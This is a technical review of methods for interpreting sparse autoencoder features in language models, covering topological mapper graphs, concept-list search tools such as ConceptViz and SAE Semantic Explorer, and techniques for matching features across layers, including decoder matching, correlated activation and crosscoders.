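A loop often means that something is periodic. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a 2024 finding by Engels, Michaud and colleagues that some SAE features form a circle corresponding to days of the week or months of the year. The circle places Sunday next to Monday instead of at the opposite end of a line. A projection that cut the circle open would hide the fact that the days repeat.

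Persistent homology can detect such a circle without a picture. If the vectors for the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, a loop appears once r reaches 51°, the angle between neighbouring days. The loop disappears when triangles can fill it in, which requires a triangle that goes all the way round. Its three sides cover seven steps, so at least one side spans three days, or 154°. The loop therefore lasts from 51° to 154°. For twelve months, it would last from 30° to 120°.

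The same post describes a circular mapper graph of the neurons' weight vectors in the first two layers of VGG16, an image classifier. The neurons along the circle respond to gradual changes from light to dark. The direction of the change presumably rotates a full turn as one goes around the circle.

A drawing of the graph can show loops that are not in the data. Suppose ε grows to 0.25 while the centres stay at 0°, 20°, 60° and 80°. Every pair of balls except 0° and 80° then shares a vector, so the graph has four nodes, five edges and two triangles, even though the six vectors lie along a simple arc. Both triangles are filled in the full nerve, because the three balls in each have a vector in common, but the drawing omits the filling. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (2026) warns that the number of cycles in a ball mapper graph mainly reflects how densely the balls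 cover the data. Readers should therefore check a loop with persistent homology before interpreting it.

### TopoAct and the shape of activations

Researchers applied these methods to activations before they had large SAE dictionaries. In the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023), studies of internal representations and activations were the largest category.

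Rathore and colleagues built an early example, TopoAct. They collected InceptionV1's activation vectors for 300,000 images, much as Carter and colleagues did for their activation atlas. But TopoAct groups the vectors in the original space instead of on a flat map. It uses 70 intervals of vector length.

In one layer, two branches lead away from a node of 381 activations whose most common classes are "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". Generated pictures along one branch resemble animal legs, and those along the other resemble distorted human faces. The mixture of classes makes sense because photographs of rugby players and elephants show both legs and faces, and photographs of wigs show faces. On UMAP and t-SNE maps, the activations from these nodes were scattered over the whole plane.

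To check that the branches were real, the researchers took about 86,000 activations from the surrounding region and projected them with PCA. The activations from the two branches formed clusters distinct from their neighbours. This is good evidence that the clusters are real but weaker evidence for the fork, because two separate clusters joined by a few ambiguous images would look much the same. The lens also affects where a fork appears. Moving along a branch means moving to longer or shorter vectors, so a different lens might shift or remove the fork.

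When applied to the language model BERT, TopoAct found a branch that separates "me" from "my". The "my" side includes the phrase "riding on me bike", where "me" is dialect for "my", so the model's activations group the word by its role in the sentence and not just by its spelling. This example is more convincing than the loops TopoAct describes. One loop has six nodes and runs through fur, noses, ears and eyes, but nothing about those body parts is periodic, and one of the nodes is too mixed to identify.

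Rathore and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, since users may adjust the settings until they see what they want. They did not test how stable their examples were with different images.

### A graph of GPT-2 features

The post on topological data analysis applies a variant of mapper to SAE features themselves. It uses Cobalt, software from BluelightAI, on OpenAI's SAE features for GPT-2 small. Each node in the graph is a group of features, labelled with the words that most often activate them.

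The post's main example is a chain of three groups. The first has labels such as "attributed to" and "associated with", the second has labels like "connect", "belong" and "refer", and the third has labels like "according to", "listening to" and "access to". The post interprets the chain as a progression from conceptual relationships to more explicit and detailed ones.

The features may have more to do with grammar than with kinds of relationship, a simpler explanation that also fits the labels. Nearly all the phrases in the first and third groups end in "to", and "to" often follows each of the verbs in the second. "Listening to" and "access to" fit the grammatical explanation better, because they don't describe a more explicit relationship than "connect" does. A researcher could compare the two explanations by checking whether the features are also active on relationship words that don't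 take "to", such as "resembles" or "contains".

The example comes from the densest region of the data, and the post leaves open whether sparser regions also have interesting structure. It does not compare the example with a random chain of groups. It does show that the method can produce a readable graph of SAE features, in which a person can step from one group to a related one.

### One class or several regions

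Rair and colleagues compared UMAP and mapper on RoBERTa-Large, a language model they had trained to recognise offensive tweets. Five people had labelled each tweet, and they often disagreed. From the same final-layer activations, UMAP drew the offensive tweets as one compact cluster, while mapper spread them over several regions.

The group then measured how uniform each connected piece of the graph was, averaging the results over six lenses:

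| Labellers who agreed | Pieces with at least 90% the same prediction | Pieces with at least 90% the same human label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 98.0% | 31.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 98.0% | 54.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 99.5% | 81.8% |

The model therefore gives nearly every tweet in a piece the same label, even where people disagree. Rair and colleagues see this as a sign of overconfidence.

High agreement on predictions is to be expected, though, because the model calculates its prediction from the same activations that mapper groups. The agreement is also less general than the paper's summary of its checks suggests. The researchers report near-perfect results across other models, but for BERT-Base only 54% to 69% of the pieces reached the 90% mark.

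The gaps between pieces may partly come from the clustering program, HDBSCAN, because the tweets it leaves out as outliers tend to be near the boundary between the two classes. With the lens that measures position between the classes, it left out 20% to 27% of the tweets. With a lens that measures a tweet's distance from the most distant training example, it left out only 2% to 4%, and at least 93% of the pieces still passed. The missing tweets therefore don't fully explain the uniformity of the pieces.

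The number of regions is less certain, because it depends on the number of intervals. UMAP's single cluster and mapper's several regions could both fairly describe the same activations at different levels of detail. Rair and colleagues advise reading such patterns in relative terms, for example by using the same settings to compare a model before and after training.

### Are the graphs more faithful than projections?

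*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* claims that a ball mapper graph shows the similarities between SAE features more faithfully than a projection does. Its tool displays a UMAP map and a ball mapper graph side by side. In one example, UMAP distorts the closeness of two features for music albums that are true nearest neighbours, but the graph puts them in the same node.

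The claim is strongest for what a node contains, because every feature in a ball is within ε of the centre, whereas a UMAP map can contain false neighbours. But two features in a ball can be much less similar to each other than to the centre. If both have a cosine similarity of s with the centre, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2s² − 1. For ε = 0.25, s can be as low as 0.75, so two features in the same ball can have a similarity of only 0.125.

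Ball mapper can also separate nearby vectors. In the ordering with balls at 0° and 80°, the vectors at 20° and 60° are 0.234 apart, which is less than the radius, yet no ball contains both and no path joins them. A missing edge is therefore weak evidence that two groups of features are far apart.

Settings that look cosmetic can also change the graph's structure. To reduce clutter, the tool limits each node to five features by default and shrinks the radius by 10% at a time until every node is within the limit. Suppose the limit in the six-vector example were three. At ε = 0.25, the ball at 60° contains four vectors, so the radius would shrink to 0.225. The ball would then no longer include the vector at 20°, and the graph would split into two pieces that appear to be unrelated families.

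Rair and colleagues point out that two nodes can be drawn next to each other without being similar, because only an edge shows that they share members. A force-directed layout pulls linked nodes together and pushes the others apart to make the graph readable. The tool's other layout puts each node at the average UMAP position of its features, which makes the graph easier to compare with the UMAP view but reintroduces UMAP's distortions.

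The paper supports its claim with examples but doesn't score either view. A direct test would sample features and count how many of each feature's 15 true nearest neighbours are in the same node or an adjacent one. For a fair comparison, the UMAP neighbourhood would have to contain the same number of features, because a ball mapper graph with a large enough radius puts the whole dictionary in one node and would get a perfect score.

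## Starting from a list of concepts

A researcher can choose some concepts first and draw only the features that match them, instead of mapping a whole dictionary. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* and call it focused exploration. The resulting picture is much smaller, and every feature in it has a label that people can recognise.

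### Matching concepts with explanations

Most tools of this kind search the features' explanations. An embedding model turns the concept into a vector c, and the tool compares c with the vector e_i for each feature's explanation. It keeps feature i if

`cos(c, e_i) > τ`

where τ is a threshold. SAE Semantic Explorer, the tool that Yan and colleagues built, gets these similarities from Neuronpedia and has a default threshold of 0.5.

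Lowering the threshold reduces missed matches (features that respond to the concept but don't appear) but adds false matches (features that appear but have little to do with the concept). This table uses invented figures to show the trade-off for a dictionary of 65,536 features, 20 of which respond to honey.

| Threshold | Honey features kept | Other features kept | Honey features as a share of all kept |
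|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19 of 20 | 655 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 15 of 20 | 33 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 8 of 20 | 3 | 73% |

At 0.5, the tool wrongly keeps only one in 2,000 of the other features, but there are so many of these features that false matches still outnumber correct ones two to one.

The same threshold can also be strict for one concept and lenient for another, because similarity depends on the wording of the query as well as its meaning. Words with several meanings are a particular problem. When Yan and colleagues searched for "fox", which is on their list as an animal, they consistently got features related to Fox News. They don't report error rates for the threshold of 0.5. A user could roughly estimate these rates by reading some features just above and just below the threshold for a few concepts.

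A tool can instead keep a fixed number of the closest matches. This avoids choosing a threshold, but the tool then returns matches even if the dictionary has no feature for the concept.

### Queries in ConceptViz

A single word is often a poor query. Someone who types "interest" might mean interest rates, hobbies or attention. In ConceptViz, GPT-4o suggests a fuller wording, and a chart shows how similar the 2,000 closest explanations are to the query. Li, Wen and colleagues describe a user who typed "plant" and got the suggestion "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". The user adopted the longer query because it had more close matches.

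A query can return more close matches without returning better ones. Machine-written explanations often begin with phrases such as "references to", so a query that begins with "words related to" may score higher partly because it is worded like an explanation. The new wording also shifts the search towards farming, which may not be what the user wanted.

ConceptViz has several ways to check a match. One is a chart that ranks passages both by how strongly they activate the feature and by how similar they are to its explanation. The two rankings should roughly agree. If a passage activates the feature strongly but has little in common with the explanation, the explanation has probably missed something. The user found in this way that the "plant" feature also responds to "plant" meaning a factory.

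The user then tried steering, which means adding the feature's decoder vector to the model's activations or subtracting it from them. The user gave the model the start of a sentence about a beautiful garden. The model wrote more about plants when the user strengthened the feature, and wrote about the surroundings and emotions instead when the user suppressed it.

In a second example, a user searched for "superhero" and found feature 6610, which responds strongly to superheroes' names. The user then asked for other features active on "Superman" and "Batman". One of them, feature 9638, responds to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that feature 9638 is specific to entertainment franchises and that feature 6610 represents heroes in general. The first conclusion is better supported, because the second depends on whether feature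 6610 responds to Hercules.

Searching by co-activation can therefore find related features that the original query ranked too low to notice. The other checks can expose false matches, but they only help with features that the search has already found.

Li, Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 12 computer science students who had some knowledge of SAEs. The students first looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then explored a subject of their choice. They liked the system, giving it average ratings from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5, but the study did not compare it with a plain text search or report how many students found a suitable feature.

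### Choosing a layer

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with its own dictionary, so a ConceptViz user has to decide which dictionary to open. To help, the system compares the query with the explanations of all 425,984 features and finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest matches. It ranks the dictionaries by how many features each contributes to the top 10, then does the same for the top 100 and the top 1,000. The dictionary with the lowest average rank comes first.

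Here is an example with three layers:

| Layer | Features in top 10 | Features in top 100 | Features in top 1,000 | Ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 25 | 300 | 1, 3, 3 | 2.33 |
| 11 | 3 | 45 | 380 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 1 | 30 | 320 | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 |

ConceptViz would recommend layer 11, although six of the ten closest matches are in layer 4. Layer 11 suits someone who wants a broad family of related features, but someone who wants a single precise feature should probably start with layer 4. Averaging the ranks also ignores the size of the differences. Layers 4 and 20 tie because layer 20's small leads in the two longer lists cancel out layer 4's large lead in the top 10. The interface shows the results for all three lists, so a careful user could notice this.

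A layer ranks high when many of its explanations resemble the query, whether or not the model relies on the concept there. For "plant", the closest matches were mostly in the early layers. The user chose layer 4 and found a feature that responds to the word itself, in both of its senses. One of the students remarked that early layers detect concrete patterns and later ones capture abstract concepts. If so, the ranking may favour early layers for any concept that is also a common word, even if the model uses its meaning more in later layers.

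### Two concept lists

SAE Semantic Explorer runs a search like this for every concept on a list. Yan and colleagues ran it with two lists on Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary of about 65,000 features for each of the model's 26 layers.

The first list, THINGSplus, comes from psychology. Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart (2023) extended a database of 1,854 objects used to study how people recognise and remember things. Crowd workers had suggested categories for the objects. The researchers kept 84 of these suggestions, then merged or removed ten and decided themselves which objects belonged in each of the rest. They then kept the 53 categories with at least 15 objects. Yan and colleagues' version of the list has 1,448 concepts, such as "panda" and "breadsticks". The missing objects may be ones that fit none of the categories.

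The list's origins limit which features a search can find. It contains only things that a photograph can show, so it has no emotions, arguments or grammar. The database also leaves out "robin", because people who saw pictures of robins consistently called them birds. A language model could easily have a feature for robins, but nobody would find it by searching for the concepts on this list.

The second list, Subjects, covers more abstract ideas. Yan and colleagues created it with a language model. It has 1,683 concepts from eight disciplines, with subtopics such as algebra, geometry and calculus under mathematics.

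### How SAE Semantic Explorer displays the matches

The user picks a list and a threshold, and a bar chart shows how many of the concepts have a match in each layer. Clicking on a layer opens a UMAP map and a ball mapper graph of its matching features. Choosing a category highlights its features in both views. Selecting a feature shows its explanation, concepts and neighbours, and a link to its Neuronpedia page.

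The tool selects features by their explanations but arranges them by their vectors. Two features therefore can't end up close together just because their explanations use similar words, which is an advantage over maps based entirely on explanations.

For the ball mapper graph, the tool calculates the distances between all pairs of features and sets the initial radius at the point where their distribution bends most sharply. It then reduces the radius in steps of 10% to limit each node to five features. Seven steps would cut the radius by more than half, so the final graph may show much finer groups than the initial radius would have produced.

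Both views leave out features that match nothing on the list, and this can change which features appear to be related. If a fox feature's 15 nearest neighbours in the dictionary are all missing from the selection, UMAP will link it to more distant features instead. Changing the threshold can therefore rearrange the map as well as add or remove points. ConceptViz avoids this by mapping the whole dictionary and highlighting the matches in blue. This makes the map more cluttered, and one of the students complained that the relevant and irrelevant features were not separate enough.

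### Findings within a layer

Yan and colleagues' clearest example of a difference between the two views is the node of music-album features, two of which UMAP separates. In layer 23, another node contains features for sugar, honey and bees, and the researchers describe it as marking a boundary between food and animals. This is more interesting than a node of only foods would be, because the graph groups bees with honey even though the list puts them in different categories. But a single feature for beekeeping might match both "honey" and "bee", in which case the node would reflect that feature rather than how the model relates food to animals.

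The tool also shows that food shares features with breakfast and dessert. We learn little about the model from this overlap, because a concept on the list can belong to several categories. If "pancake" is listed under both food and breakfast, any feature that matches it automatically counts towards both.

Using the Subjects list, Yan and colleagues found a path through the graph from computer science to mathematics, in which each node shares features with the next. They take this to illustrate how the model encodes relationships between fields. But any two nodes in a connected graph have a path between them, even if their subjects are unrelated. The path would be better evidence if it were much shorter than most others, or if the topics along it changed steadily from one field to the other.

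### Findings across layers

Yan and colleagues also describe how the THINGSplus map changes with depth. The features are densely clustered in the early layers, gradually separate into two large clusters in the middle layers, and come back together in the later ones. The group suggests that the model first forms broad representations, then specialised ones, and finally combines them into higher-level abstractions. The ball mapper graph shows several smaller clusters in the middle layers instead of two large ones.

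These observations are hard to interpret even if maps of different layers can be compared. The paper doesn't identify what the two large clusters have in common. Each layer has a different set of matching features, and UMAP can create or exaggerate gaps. The smaller clusters could partly reflect the limit of five features per node, because a layer with more crowded features needs a smaller radius, which tends to break up the graph.

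In another comparison, features for food and electronic devices are mixed together in layer 0 but form more distinct groups in layer 25. This seems at odds with the idea that the later layers integrate concepts. The two large clusters could merge while these categories separate if the features form a single cloud in which each category has its own region. But then the merging would not show that the model had combined the categories.

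The Subjects map changes less from layer to layer. Yan and colleagues think this is because academic fields are abstract and harder to separate. The list may also contribute, since academic subjects have more in common with one another than pandas and breadsticks do.

Some local relationships persist across layers. For instance, the feature that matches "fox" repeatedly has "wolf" as its nearest neighbour in the same node. This is odd for a feature related to Fox News, but the feature may respond to the word "fox" in general, and its explanation may be too narrow.

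One of the paper's aims was to test quantitatively whether similar features have similar meanings, but it reports no such measurement. The workshop paper says it presents "only a few representative cases". The 53 categories form 1,378 pairs, and the examples involve only a handful of them. These examples show that the tool can find patterns worth investigating, but not how common those patterns are.

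### Anthropic's coverage test

A list of concepts can also help measure what a dictionary is missing. Templeton and colleagues found features for about 60% of London boroughs in their 34-million-feature dictionary. For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token, instead of searching all the explanations. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of it. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, just passed, but one that said "such as" Feynman did not.

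The 60% may be too low. The group notes elsewhere that the most active features on a prompt often relate to its syntax, punctuation or particular words, so a borough's feature could exist but fall outside the top five. It could also have an explanation too vague to pass. Even if a borough has no feature of its own, the dictionary may represent it through a combination of others. The group points out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

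The group then examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each occurred in text similar to the training data. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was similar in all four categories, slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, this is roughly one occurrence per 12 million tokens.

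This pattern held for all three of the group's dictionaries, which makes it more useful than the borough figure alone. But the frequency counts are approximate, since a search for "lead", for example, also counts the verb. The group couldn't tell whether the frequency that matters is the one in the SAE's training data or in Claude's, because the two were very similar.

If the same rule applied to the Gemma 2 dictionaries in SAE Semantic Explorer, a concept would need to occur about once in 65,000 tokens to have a 50% chance of getting its own feature. "Cat" probably occurs that often, but "breadsticks" almost certainly doesn't. A search for "breadsticks" could still find a general feature for bread, and the bar chart would then show the concept as present in that layer. Templeton and colleagues would reject the same match as too broad. The number of concepts with a match may therefore be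 higher than the number with their own features.

### Finding features without their explanations

Starting from examples of a concept can find a feature even when its explanation is wrong. Templeton and colleagues mainly searched this way, giving the model a prompt about the concept and looking at which features were most active. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five included features for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, and famous landmarks.

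To filter out irrelevant features, they often used several prompts about the concept and kept only the features active on all of them. They also removed features active on prompts about something else. In one case, the features for an image of the Golden Gate Bridge became much more relevant after the researchers removed those that also responded to a picture of Taylor Swift. They still used explanations to see at a glance what each feature was about, but they no longer missed features because of bad explanations.

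In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) develops this approach for a model that generates images. His method uses another program to outline the object in each picture, then compares the features active inside the outline with those active on other objects. It ranks the features by this difference and looks for the smallest number of top features that a classifier needs to distinguish the object from its background at least 95% as accurately as it can with the whole dictionary.

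This replaces the threshold on text similarity with a test of what the features detect, and it allows for concepts that involve several features. It takes more preparation, though, because each concept needs its own examples. A researcher can embed the 1,448 words in THINGSplus immediately, but would have to collect or generate texts for every one of them to use a method like Baker's. The researcher would also still have to choose a layer, since Baker searches each layer separately.

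### What a list leaves out

The main objection to starting from a list is that a search can then find only what the list's author thought to include. Marcílio-Jr and Eler argue that searches for particular concepts are "inherently local" and do little to help find unexpected families of features or understand how large groups relate.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take this further. They argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that researchers couldn't specify in advance, and less useful for working with known ones. In one evaluation they cite, classifiers that used SAE features were no better than ones that used the model's raw activations at detecting 113 known concepts. In another, prompting and fine-tuning were both better than SAEs at making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. (They also mention more recent results that are more favourable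 to SAEs.)

Some of the features SAEs learn are unlikely to appear on anybody's list of concepts. An SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress learned a feature for people named Katie or Kathryn, and one trained on general text learned a feature for things that end in "it". A search for animals, foods and academic subjects would miss both.

The objection is weaker when the researcher knows the concept but not its importance. Peng and colleagues count a concept as unknown if the researcher doesn't know beforehand that it is the answer to their question. Their example is someone who knows what surprise is, but not that it predicts how many people click on a headline. A long enough list could include "surprise" and help them discover this. SAE Semantic Explorer is meant to show how a dictionary arranges known concepts, not to detect them more accurately than a classifier can, so the negative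 results don't count directly against it.

Yan and colleagues' main argument for using a list is that many SAE features are poor. Some respond to several unrelated things, and others have no clear meaning, so the group questions whether it makes sense to display them all at once. This is a good argument for leaving out poor features, but a list of concepts is an unreliable way to do it. A feature with several unrelated meanings will pass if its explanation mentions one that is on the list, while a clear feature will be left out if its explanation is wrong or its subject is not listed. The group acknowledges that the results depend heavily on the quality of the explanations. Someone who mainly wants to remove poor features could filter them by how well their explanations predict when they are active, without choosing any concepts in advance.

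Starting from a list of concepts is easier to justify when the researcher has a specific question, such as whether a model keeps food concepts separate from animal concepts. Most features in the dictionary are irrelevant to that question, and leaving them out makes the answer easier to see.

Researchers can also check what their list has missed by reading a random sample of the features that didn't match anything. If 3% of those features concern a subject that the list omits, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. They can then add the subject and search again. This method rarely finds small families of features. A family of ten among 60,000 unmatched features would have less than a 2% chance of appearing in the sample.

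## Following features from layer to layer

A map of one dictionary covers one layer, but a language model computes its answer over many layers. To follow a concept through the model, a researcher has to match features in one layer to corresponding features in the next.

### Why layers are hard to compare

Each layer usually has its own dictionary. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, in two sizes at each of four positions in all 32 layers. Each dictionary numbers its features separately, so feature 500 in layer 10 is generally unrelated to feature 500 in layer 11. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired features by number in the Gemma Scope dictionaries and found a large mismatch between their vectors.

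Separately fitted maps are also hard to compare because a projection has no fixed orientation. Suppose UMAP places four features from one layer as in map A and their counterparts in the next layer as in map B or map C.

| Feature | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| sugar | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| honey | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| wolf | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (−4, 0) |
| fox | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) | (−4, 2) |

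In all three maps, sugar and honey are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are wolf and fox. Map B is map A after a quarter turn, so the animals are at the top instead of on the right, but every distance is the same. In map C, the animals are on the other side of the foods. Honey is 5 from wolf instead of 3, so no rotation or reflection can turn map C into map A. Maps A and C would still have almost the same UMAP loss, because long distances affect it so little.

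If the maps differ only by a rotation or reflection, a researcher can remove the difference by finding the turn Q that minimises

`Σ ‖Q a_i − b_i‖²`

where a_i and b_i are the positions of matching features on the two maps. This method, called Procrustes alignment, fixes map B but not map C.

A joint projection runs UMAP once on the features of both layers, placing them on the same plane. Bricken and colleagues did this for dictionaries of different sizes from the same layer. For this to work across layers, the vectors must have the same number of dimensions, and each direction must mean roughly the same thing in both layers. If the residual stream has shifted between the layers, the map may just show one cloud per layer. Embedding the features' explanations instead avoids this problem, but errors in the explanations then affect the map.

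An aligned projection keeps one map per layer and fits them together, minimising

`cost(A) + cost(B) + μ Σ ‖a_i − b_i‖²`

where the costs are UMAP's own and μ sets how strongly matching features hold each other in place. Map C would incur a penalty of 128μ relative to map A, because wolf and fox have each moved 8 units, so UMAP would choose a layout like map A instead. The umap-learn software includes a version of this method. A high μ can also hold a feature in place when its neighbours have changed, so a feature that stays still on an aligned map may not have stayed the same. Without alignment, it is hard to interpret changes such as the clusters that Yan and colleagues saw separate and rejoin across layers in SAE Semantic Explorer.

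Procrustes alignment and aligned projection both require knowing which features match. Inputs are easier to match across layers than features, because the same input passes through every layer, while a feature in one layer's dictionary may have no counterpart in the next. For small networks, Paluzo-Hidalgo builds a topological graph of the data points at each layer and uses the shared inputs to map each node to a node in the next layer's graph. This makes it possible to follow a group of points as it merges with others.

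### Matching decoder vectors

Comparing decoder vectors is the way to find counterparts that takes the least computation. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov pair the vectors of two dictionaries one-to-one so that the total squared difference between paired vectors is as small as possible. For vectors of length 1, this is the same as maximising the sum of the pairs' cosine similarities.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, drop the one-to-one requirement. For a feature with decoder vector f, they choose the feature k in the earlier dictionary with the highest similarity:

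`match(f) = argmax_k (f · d_k)`

The two rules can give different matches. Suppose later feature X has a similarity of 0.9 with earlier feature P and 0.8 with earlier feature Q, while later feature Y has a similarity of 0.85 with P and 0.1 with Q. The one-to-one rule pairs X with Q and Y with P, because 0.8 + 0.85 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. The nearest-match rule traces both X and Y back to P, which makes more sense if P has split in two. Both rules always return a match, however poor, so a researcher still has to check its similarity.

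Balagansky and colleagues also adjust for scale, because activations grow with depth. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, so each feature has a threshold θ below which it is inactive. The researchers multiply each decoder vector by its feature's θ, which gives the smallest contribution the feature can make when active. Matching these rescaled vectors produced more pairs with similar explanations, according to a language model that compared the explanations.

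After layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, many pairs had the same meaning. The similarity faded with distance but lasted for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. This may be due more to the SAEs than to the model. The SAEs for the first five layers average between 59 and 141 active features per token, while those for layers 5 to 24 average between 68 and 83. When the group chose SAEs with more similar numbers of active features, the matches predicted the next layer's activations better.

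In another test, the group replaced the active features at one layer with their matches in the next, then used those matches to rebuild the next layer's activations. Beyond layer 10, this did little harm to the model's predictions. But reusing the earlier layer's own reconstruction worked about as well, so the result is stronger evidence that neighbouring layers are similar than that the features were matched correctly.

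### Where a feature comes from

Laptev and colleagues compare each residual-stream feature with the dictionaries for the previous residual stream and for the outputs of the current layer's MLP and attention blocks. The best similarity in each suggests where the feature came from:

| Previous residual stream | MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | carried over |
| high | high | already present, then processed in this layer |
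| low | high | new in this layer |
| low | low | unexplained |

What counts as high differs from layer to layer. The dictionaries must also share a vector space, but Gemma Scope's attention vectors have 2,048 numbers and its residual-stream vectors have 2,304, so the group had to train new attention SAEs.

To check the method, the researchers ran Gemma 2 2B on web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code, and recorded which of each active feature's matches were also active. In layers 0 to 5, many features had no active match. From layer 16, a growing share had an active match only in the previous residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer seemed to come from the MLP alone. The later layers therefore seem to create fewer new features and carry over more from earlier layers.

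The group also removed a feature's match from the activations to see whether the feature itself switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. Removing one match had less effect when several were active, which suggests that they all contribute.

The group repeated the matching from layer to layer to build flow graphs that trace a feature back through the whole model. Errors add up with each match. If each link had a 95% chance of being right, a chain of ten would be entirely right only 60% of the time. Balagansky and colleagues found that chained matches worked well for nearby layers but diverged from direct matches for layers further apart.

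As a practical test, Laptev and colleagues tried to stop the model writing about advanced physics. Suppressing features across several layers of the flow graphs worked better than suppressing only the ten features the graphs started from. The comparison did not include an equally large set of features chosen another way, so some of the improvement may come from suppressing more features rather than from the links between them.

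### Matching by correlated activation

Researchers can instead link features that are active on the same tokens, even if their decoder vectors point in different directions. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens and compared all pairs of features in adjacent layers. They counted a feature as passed through if its activation correlated at 0.95 or higher with that of a feature in the next layer. A feature "disappears" if it has no such match in the next layer and "appears" if it has none in the previous layer.

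More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. Others passed through several layers almost unchanged. One chain of features for panic runs from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of at least 0.96 throughout. The features' explanations vary much more, from "the word 'panic'" to "a sense of urgency or crisis". Comparing explanations could easily fail to link these features, which is another reason to doubt that so few features persist in the early layers of Gemma 2.

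The 0.95 threshold also misses some real links. Suppose a broad feature is active on 4,000 tokens, and a narrower one in the next layer is active on 999 of those and one other token. If each feature is either on or off, their correlation is about 999/√(4,000 × 1,000), or 0.50. The broad feature would count as having disappeared and the narrow one as having appeared, although the narrow one is almost never active without the broad one.

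Two one-way measures reveal links of this kind. Necessity is the share of tokens activating the later feature that also activate the earlier one, which is 0.999 in this example. Sufficiency is the share of tokens activating the earlier feature that also activate the later one, which is 0.25. The group used necessity to find a feature for "evidence" in layer 2 that responds to courtrooms, economics and science, and a related feature in layer 4 that specialises in court evidence.

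They also looked for features with exactly two such partners, which might work like logic gates. A layer 2 feature for Estonia is active almost only when two layer 1 features are both active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. The group compares this to an AND gate, but a true AND gate would also switch on whenever both inputs were active, which necessity doesn't test.

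A disappearing feature might still be in the model but missing from the next layer's dictionary. To test this, the researchers looked for the feature's direction in the part of the next layer's activation that that layer's SAE failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of it, and suggest that such features split or merge.

In Gemma 2, more features carry over in the later layers, whereas in GPT-2 fewer do. The models may differ, but the two groups also count differently. Balcells and colleagues require near-identical activity, while Laptev and colleagues count a feature as carried over if its closest match is active on the same token and the matches in the other blocks are not. Applying both rules to the same model would show how much the choice of rule affects the result. Until then, any percentage of persisting features means little without the matching rule and threshold.

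### One dictionary for several layers

Another approach avoids matching altogether by training one dictionary on several layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, treat the activations from every layer as separate training examples for a single SAE. Apart from a term to prevent dead features, the objective is

`‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x)`

Dividing by the variance stops the layers with the largest activations from dominating. Feature 500 has the same decoder vector at every layer, and a simple heatmap can show where it is active.

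The researchers expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay active on that token in later layers. Instead, most features were active at only one layer for any given token, but at different layers for different tokens. For example, a feature might be active at layer 3 on one token and layer 9 on another, so that its layer number has a variance of 9 across the two tokens but 0 within each. In the Pythia models, the average variance in layer number for a single feature across all tokens was 54% to 88% of the total variance across all features. The variance within a single token was about 1% to 10% of the variance for that feature.

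This seems to conflict with the evidence that features persist for about five layers. One possible reason is that separate SAEs can use a different decoder vector for a feature at each layer as its direction drifts, while a multi-layer SAE has to use one fixed vector or switch to another feature. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift by translating each layer's activations into a form closer to the last layer's. Features then spread over slightly more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

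### Crosscoders

A crosscoder allows for drift by giving each feature a different decoder vector at each layer. It reads the activations of all L layers at once and produces a single list of feature strengths:

`z = f(Σ_ℓ E_ℓᵀ x_ℓ + b)`

`x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ z + b_ℓ`

Here E_ℓ and D_ℓ are the encoder and decoder weights for layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error averaged over the layers, while f keeps only a few features active. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this type acausal, because it reconstructs the same layers it reads. A causal crosscoder predicts later layers from earlier ones, and a third type compares two models.

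*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a shared feature can replace a chain of near-copies, which makes a computation easier to trace. But each shared feature has only one strength per token, so a researcher can't plot how its activity changes with depth. Lawson and colleagues rejected a similar design for this reason. The lengths of a feature's decoder vectors show its relative contribution at each layer, but these proportions are the same for every token.

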